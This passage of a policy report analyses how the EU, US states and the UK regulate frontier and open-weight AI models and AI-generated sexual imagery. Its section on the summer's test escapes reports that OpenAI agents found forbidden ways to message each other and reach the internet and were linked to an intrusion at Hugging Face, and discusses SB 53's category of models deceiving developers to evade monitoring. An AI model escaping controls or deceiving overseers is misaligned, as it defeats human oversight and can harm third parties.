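Incident reporting has also drawn complaints. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission has not announced any fine or recall under the new powers.

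The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. The package also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a problem that xAI's Grok had made prominent. The official text shows no change to Article 53, so the open-source exemption is unchanged.

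### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted against DeepSeek, a developer of open-weight models, before the AI Act's rules for models took effect. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and also offered it through a free app. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the app what personal data they collected, where they stored it and on what legal basis. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

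The order rested on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and concerned the data that users sent to DeepSeek, so it did not affect the weights. An Italian who downloaded R1 and ran it at home sent DeepSeek nothing. Microsoft had also added R1 to its own cloud service the day before the order, so businesses could use the model without dealing with the Chinese companies. The order therefore addressed the privacy problem the Garante had identified, but it would have done very little to prevent harmful uses of R1, because the model remained available.

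Data-protection law might still apply to the weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It added that an authority could order a developer to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. The Board also expects businesses that use such a model to check how the developer made it. An authority could therefore act against an Italian company running R1 even if DeepSeek ignored it, but in practice it could do little about private copies.

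Cerqueira Da Costa describes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as entirely beyond the EU's reach. The closest precedent is Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines. Cerqueira Da Costa's view seems too pessimistic for companies that want European customers, though less so for those that only give their weights away. Alibaba has a substantial business in Europe, and Italy's competition authority later closed a separate consumer investigation into DeepSeek after the company promised to warn users more clearly about false answers.

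### Liability for defective models

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation themselves. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the case without excessive difficulty, a court can presume the defect or its link to the damage.

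Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they can do so for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. So Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the OpenAI intrusion.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would normally cover a university that publishes a model for research, but not a company that charges for the software or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for more than security and compatibility. Whether it covers a company that gives its weights away and earns money from hosting the same model is less clear. The Directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, and courts have yet to decide whether published weights meet that description.

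Suppose a company in Milan builds a home-care assistant on a downloaded model, and the assistant tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of medicine. The patient can sue the company as the assistant's manufacturer, even if the fault was in the model. If a university developed the model outside any commercial activity, the company alone is liable. If a business supplied it commercially, the patient may also be able to sue that business as the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a model and sells the new version also counts as a manufacturer.

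A company that pays a victim may struggle to recover the money from the model's developer. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that businesses running open-weight models themselves may lack the promises of compensation that come with many hosted services, and must handle security and monitoring. If the Milan company used a free model from an overseas developer, it might have no contract to rely on and no practical way to collect.

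## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and other US states

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. These laws require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. California's and New York's laws don't exempt open-weight models, but they also don't require developers to be able to withdraw a model, a requirement no open-weight developer could meet. California had tried a stricter approach in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047.

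### SB 1047 and the shutdown requirement

SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that the model would not cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million.

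The bill extended the original developer's duty of care to altered copies of its model, including those that others fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning used more operations than that and cost more than $10 million, the company doing it became the developer of a new model. Removing safeguards takes very little computing power, so the original developer would have had to consider almost every copy with its safeguards removed.

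Open-weight developers objected to both rules. Early versions of the bill did not clearly limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but lawmakers added that limit in the summer of 2024. The rule on altered copies remained a problem. Meta and other opponents argued that a developer cannot foresee or prevent everything other people do with its model. The bill required only reasonable care, so a careful developer might have complied. But nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a model whose safeguards anyone could remove, and a cautious company might have decided not to publish.

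Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that later bills, including California's SB 53, dropped SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as leaving companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies verify their claims.

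The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", or a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and responds to incidents. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version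 and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The exception for publicly available information requires a source other than a general-purpose model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another AI model would have given the same one.

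Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

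A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident excludes many ordinary crimes. For example, a criminal who directs a model as it hacks a hospital is providing human oversight, so the developer would probably not have to report the attack unless the model escaped control and somebody was hurt.

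The law also protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover legal fees.

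The penalty for breaking the safety and reporting rules is at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU can fine such a company at least fifteen times as much.

### New York and Illinois

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was tougher than the final one, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it, and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version copies most of SB 53's definitions.

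Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
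| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing its conclusion. In Illinois, reports go to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

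New York also requires something close to registration. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of the office that oversees the law. A closed developer that refused to file could block customers in New York, while an open-weight developer could block New Yorkers from downloading the weights from its own site, but they could still get them elsewhere. The Act applies to models "operating" in the state, so it seems to cover a model run there by someone unconnected to the developer, although the developer might not be the one operating it in that case.

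The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures, but they do not independently measure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar efforts elsewhere, and called the result a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the country. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, which represents start-ups, points out that rules for the largest models still affect the small companies that build products on them. Connecticut's legislature also passed a broad AI bill in 2026 that covers frontier models, as LexBlog reported.

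### The two Massachusetts proposals

Massachusetts may go further. On 24 July 2026, its Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent evaluators to examine leading models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The evaluators would publish their findings, but the state could not use them to halt AI development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Unlike the Illinois auditors, these evaluators would judge a model's danger independently of its developer's guidelines.

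Anthropic supports this version and called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI endorsed a weaker bill without the independent testing, published findings or civil penalties. According to Axios, the stronger version requires testing every six months, but The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* and Ryan both give an interval of about four months.

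OpenAI argues that frequent reviews would delay models that defenders need against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts reviews would be like repeatedly taking the engine apart. The comparison fairly describes the difference in effort, but an annual check of whether a company kept its promises would not reveal a new danger that the promises had never covered. The Senate text also gives the state no power to stop a release, so any delay would come mainly from cooperating with evaluators.

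Evaluators could carry out such reviews more easily on an open-weight model, because they could download the weights. But if they found a serious danger four months after release, acting on it would be harder.

The proposal may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version of the bill has no AI provisions and that negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. They have until 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the AI rules in the original proposal, would also have to agree to them.

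### Three developers under the same rules

Suppose that three companies have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A large laboratory sells access to a closed model, a large technology company publishes its weights, and a start-up with $20 million in revenue also publishes its weights. California's law would impose these duties:

| Duty | Large closed laboratory | Large company releasing weights | Small open-weight start-up |
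|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about the model by release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments by release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Face civil penalties for breaking these rules | Yes | Yes | No |

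The two large companies have identical duties because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which includes uploading weights. The framework must describe how a company protects its "unreleased" weights, so this requirement no longer applies to a model once its developer has published the weights. Neither company needs permission or has to notify the state before release, and both can publish their reports on the day the model comes out.

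The start-up has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. It must also report incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not use it to punish the start-up for ignoring these duties. New York's penalties also apply only to large developers.

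Suppose a criminal uses each model to help make a biological weapon, and hundreds of people die. The closed laboratory can report from its records how the model responded to the criminal and which safeguard failed. The two open-weight developers have no such records and may never learn that their models were used.

California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from discovery, so a developer that doesn't know about an incident hasn't missed the deadline. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so a victim or a security firm could provide information the developer lacks. But neither California nor New York explicitly requires open-weight developers to look for misuse of their models. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, which could include monitoring public reports, but they decide how much of this to do.

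If the criminal used a version that somebody else had fine-tuned, whoever altered it would almost never be a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used. The original developer must report incidents involving its own models, but it is less clear whether the altered version still counts as one of them. Hochul's memorandum on signing the RAISE Act suggested that it did. Under the agreed changes, a report about a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified could "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended Act's reporting section does not contain that sentence, but it does not stop a developer from explaining what it doesn't know.

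### Whether the 10^26 line still catches frontier models

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, from December 2026, casts doubt on the compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California would calculate the same totals, those models are not frontier models under SB 53.

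The statute's method of counting matters here. It adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose that a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The finished model exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does on its own. If the company later uses another 10^25 operations to train a new version from it, that version's total is 1.2 × 10^26. A developer that counted only the new training for each release would get a far lower figure than the cumulative total the law requires.

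The statutory total may still leave out a lot of relevant computation. SB 53 does not mention the operations used to generate training data, which the EU generally counts, or those used to train a larger model that the developer then distilled into a smaller one. New York's original Act covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computing cost was above $5 million, but the amended version dropped that rule.

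SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic. "Most" implies that some of its 2026 models were above the line, and training even one such model makes a company a frontier developer. However, the law's main duties apply only to frontier models. Anthropic would not have to produce a transparency report for a smaller model, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving one. The whistleblower protections cover all general-purpose models, so an Anthropic employee could safely report a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model even if the company had no duty to report it.

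The threshold excludes open-weight developers more completely. Even Llama 3.1 405B is well below it, and a company that has only trained models of that size is not a frontier developer, so it has no obligations under SB 53. Although the law treats open and closed models alike, in practice it may cover very few open ones.

The revenue test can also produce odd results. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but has almost no sales does not count as a large developer. Companies that give their weights away may stay below the revenue threshold longer than rivals that charge for access. A separate question is whether such thresholds answer the criticism that safety rules protect established companies.

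California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. Kaplan's statement that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high suggests that they can't. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold would require another law.

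### Incident reports, enforcement and the summer's test escapes

The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law and the state has not published a count. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but it will be anonymized and might not show whether the models were open or closed. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

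California has not announced any lawsuit under SB 53 either. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The two sides disagreed about how to read the framework, which OpenAI had written itself, and similar disagreements are likely in any case about compliance with a framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, leaving the Attorney General to rely on the press, whistleblowers and suspicion. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, address this weakness.

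The summer's test escapes were an early test of the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, so it could apply to OpenAI's unreleased research model. None of the escapes is known to have injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage, so they would have to qualify as deception. OpenAI's agents found forbidden ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, which might count as deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not trying to provoke deception. California would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk and that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's cases fit the deception category less well because its models used an internet connection that people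 had left open by mistake.

If the Hugging Face intrusion qualified, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July. From that date, California's 15-day limit would have ended on 4 August, and New York's 72-hour limit, which was not yet in force, would have ended on 23 July. A prosecutor might instead count from late May, when an OpenAI team saw some of the earlier behaviour, although the intrusion had not yet happened.

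No state has announced action under a frontier AI law over the escapes, and California's was the only such law in force at the time. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on consumer protection law. A Massachusetts Senate committee reported the text of that state's proposal on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose models had attacked Hugging Face, so the proposal was not a response to the escapes. Ziosi recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Lowering the injury and damage thresholds would be one way to do so, and would oblige companies to report accidents like these while they were still relatively harmless.

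### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, but has so far declined to. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed again in December when they tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Frontier laws that mainly require disclosure may be harder to challenge than laws that restrict what a model can do,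 although a company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that regulate AI development.

These efforts had not displaced the three laws by autumn. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, still treats them as the main American rules for frontier models and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. A company that serves the whole country must comply with all three, so together they work as a national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

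SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California may let companies follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead if that standard is at least as strict. New York has a similar rule but still requires copies of the reports. The White House's voluntary review would be a poor substitute because, as far as the public knows, it concerns testing before release and sets no deadlines for reporting incidents. It also exempts American open-weight models, which the state laws cover above the compute threshold.

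## Sexual images made with Grok and with downloadable image models

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on catastrophes, so they do not cover a model that turns someone's holiday photograph into a nude picture. Governments have used criminal law, privacy law and the rules for online platforms to deal with sexual images of real people who did not consent and images of child sexual abuse. People have made both kinds of image with hosted generators, such as xAI's chatbot Grok, and with downloadable ones, such as Stable Diffusion.

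### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X, the social network in the same group as xAI, began asking Grok in public posts to undress people in photographs. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the victims were women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and the images were made from ordinary photos posted online. X first responded by warning that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But Grok was still producing the images on 7 January, according to Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026).

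| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Asked X to explain |
| 9 January | X | Limited image-making through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
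| 14 January | X | Announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| 23 January | Malaysia | Lifted its block |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X |
| 1 February | Indonesia | Lifted its block on conditions |

Malaysia's regulator said it had sent X two notices and that X had replied mainly by pointing to its system for user complaints. Both countries restored access after X promised further safeguards. People could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, but the blocks still cut the company off from two large markets within a fortnight of the first complaints.

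The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted over 11 days. From this it estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images. It is better described as an estimate of sexualised images that appear to show children, some of which might not be illegal everywhere.

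X's changes were fast but incomplete. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok afterwards, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on xAI's platform.

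### Slow cases and a gap in British law

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has reached a finding. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's announcement in mid-January but kept its case open. It then sent X legally binding demands for information. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced an audit in which its researchers would use X and Grok through their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company reply before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

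The investigation covers X as a place where people share images, but not the separate Grok app and website. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mostly regulates what users share with each other and what search engines find, so an image that a chatbot makes for one person in private is generally outside it. If the image is pornographic, the service may have to check users' ages, but Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok for making illegal images. The UK's privacy regulator has wider scope and is investigating how xAI developed Grok and whether the company used appropriate safeguards. So although a developer can easily change a closed model, a regulator may lack the legal power to make it do so.

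The Commission's case was still unresolved on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. It rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a low risk. The EU has fined X €120 million under the same Act, but Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that this fine concerned the site's blue checkmarks.

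X made the January changes under pressure from blocks, investigations and publicity, and could make them overnight because it ran the only copy of the image generator. Completed legal processes had little to do with the speed of the changes.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

The first evidence of a problem with the downloadable model Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from its training data. The German nonprofit LAION had published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the internet. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway put on Hugging Face in October 2022.

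In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 suspected child abuse images among the dataset's entries. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known abuse images, without looking at the pictures themselves, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the matches. The true number was probably higher, because many links had died and the method could detect only known images.

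LAION withdrew the dataset at once, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links. The Stanford report had also recommended that sites stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked adequate safeguards. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in late August 2024, about eight months after the report and 22 months after the model's release. It gave no reason. By then users had downloaded the model millions of times and built thousands of variants on it, and other accounts soon offered copies on the same site.

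A safer successor did not solve the problem either. In 2022, Stability AI, which had paid for much of the work on the original model, filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users disliked the result and stayed with the older version.

The Stanford group could find the original fault in LAION-5B because the dataset was public. Vergnolle notes that plaintiffs now accuse xAI of training Grok on child abuse material. Outsiders cannot search xAI's training data to test this accusation, so settling it will probably take a court order.

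### What the Internet Watch Foundation's figures can establish

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds illegal images of children and gets them removed. Its analysts review reports from the public and the police, search for material themselves, and assess each item against UK law. In 2025 they identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. They placed about 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category.

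Analysts are encountering far more AI videos, but these numbers do not estimate how many are in circulation. The total depends on where analysts look, and they may not recognise the most realistic videos. It also does not separate the videos by tool, because analysts can seldom prove from a finished file which model made it.

Evidence about which tools offenders use comes mainly from what they tell each other. For a 2023 study, the IWF examined a month of posts on one dark-web forum and found 2,978 AI images that broke UK law. Users there mostly discussed openly available software, Stable Diffusion above all, and the IWF warned that offenders could run it offline with no chance of detection. But in January 2026 its analysts found illegal images of girls on a similar forum, where users boasted of making them with Grok. Offenders evidently use any tool that will produce the images. The IWF's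 evidence supports the view that downloadable models have been central to this abuse, but it doesn't show what percentage of the images came from either kind of model.

### Sites that host models and sites that sell pictures

Since nobody can recall the downloaded copies, authorities and campaigners have pressured the businesses that help distribute them. Civitai, a site where people share image models, lost its card-payment processor in May 2025 because of its explicit content. That same month, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to depict real people, although no government had required it to. But by July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to another site, Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

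"Nudify" sites are easier targets. They sell altered photographs to people who could not or would not run a model themselves. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer reachable from California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. That same month, Meta filed suit in Hong Kong against the company behind CrushAI for repeatedly advertising such apps on Meta's platforms. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies and search engines to stop serving nudify sites and apps. California's AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, lets prosecutors sue a company that knowingly keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving notice.

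Some of these sites use open-weight models. Mantzarlis (2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*) found that at least two of the largest sent photos to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A regulator can close such a site without restricting the model, but someone else can open another site that uses it.

Nine of the ten most-visited sites of this kind still opened in Germany and Italy on 2 December 2026, the first day of an EU ban. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was to have customers tick a box confirming consent. Mantzarlis tested them with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person, and none refused it because of its content. A test with a real photograph would be stronger evidence, but it could harm someone or break the law.

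### Prosecuting the people who make the images

Criminal law applies to users of either kind of model, but police must find them to enforce it. In October 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to make abuse images from photographs of real children and selling the images. In February 2025 police in 19 countries arrested 25 people in an operation against a Danish-run site for AI-generated abuse images. Investigators could trace the site's customers through their accounts and payments.

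Possessing a sexual image of a child is an offence in the UK even if the image is entirely artificial. This matters most for downloaded models, because a person who makes images at home and shares them with nobody leaves little other evidence of a crime. American law is less clear. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the possession charge against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of making thousands of images with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected the possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed the dismissal, and the charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead. Images that show an identifiable real child have much less constitutional protection than wholly invented ones.

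### Laws that apply whoever holds the weights

| Law | What it forbids or requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence of creating intimate images | Making or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent | In force since 6 February |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing such images; removal by platforms within 48 hours | Criminal part in force since May 2025, removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
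| EU ban in the AI Act | Selling, supplying or using certain systems that make intimate or child abuse images | In force since 2 December |
| UK offence covering AI tools | Making, possessing or supplying a tool made for child abuse images | Still a bill in February; start date depends on ministers |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Platforms that carry users' content must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties even for a first failure, including against nonprofits. The removal requirement covers images but not software, so it applies equally to images posted by Grok's account on X and to posted images that were made on a home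 computer, but it does not require Hugging Face to remove a model. It also does not cover images that a person makes and keeps private.

The UK has taken a similar approach to platforms. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. Such measures work on images from any source.

The British offence covering AI tools goes further by making a kind of model illegal in itself. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would set a sentence of up to five years in prison for anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images. A general image generator would not qualify merely because someone could misuse it, but a version fine-tuned for this purpose would. The police could then charge a person who had the file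 without finding any images, and a site that knowingly hosted it would also risk prosecution.

The bill was still before the House of Lords in February 2026, and Ofcom's list of relevant crimes that month did not include the tool offence. Ministers usually set the start date for British offences of this kind in commencement regulations after a bill becomes law, so those regulations determine whether the offence covers a particular act.

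The bill also includes a government proposal to let ministers authorise selected AI companies and child-protection bodies to test, under conditions, whether a model can produce child abuse images. Such tests have been legally risky for developers because producing even one image could be a crime. Testing would be especially useful before a developer publishes a model's weights. The EU's new rules likewise accept testing for compliance with its ban on child abuse images. However, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that the relevant defence depends on the law of each member state.

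### How the EU ban treats open models

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans supplying a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden images. It also bans supplying a system if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Grok in early January would have been a strong candidate for the second ban. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report to it. However, the regulation's preamble takes into account how the provider released the system and names open-source releases as an example, so the developer of a downloadable model would not have to correct misuse that it has no way to correct.

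The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch had warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that the ban could go too far for open-source AI. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Koever (2026) writes that the final rules take this into account by making a person who removes an open model's safeguards responsible for the result, which is treated as a new system.

It is unclear what counts as a "significant" modification. If removing a model's safeguards takes only a few minutes, a regulator could argue that the modification is minor and that the original developer remains responsible. The developer could reply that any deliberate removal is significant, however quick. The Commission has published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, and it would be useful for them to clarify this. The AI Act's one-third test for modified models would be a poor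 guide.

The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. The AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so private use at home is mostly left to national criminal law.

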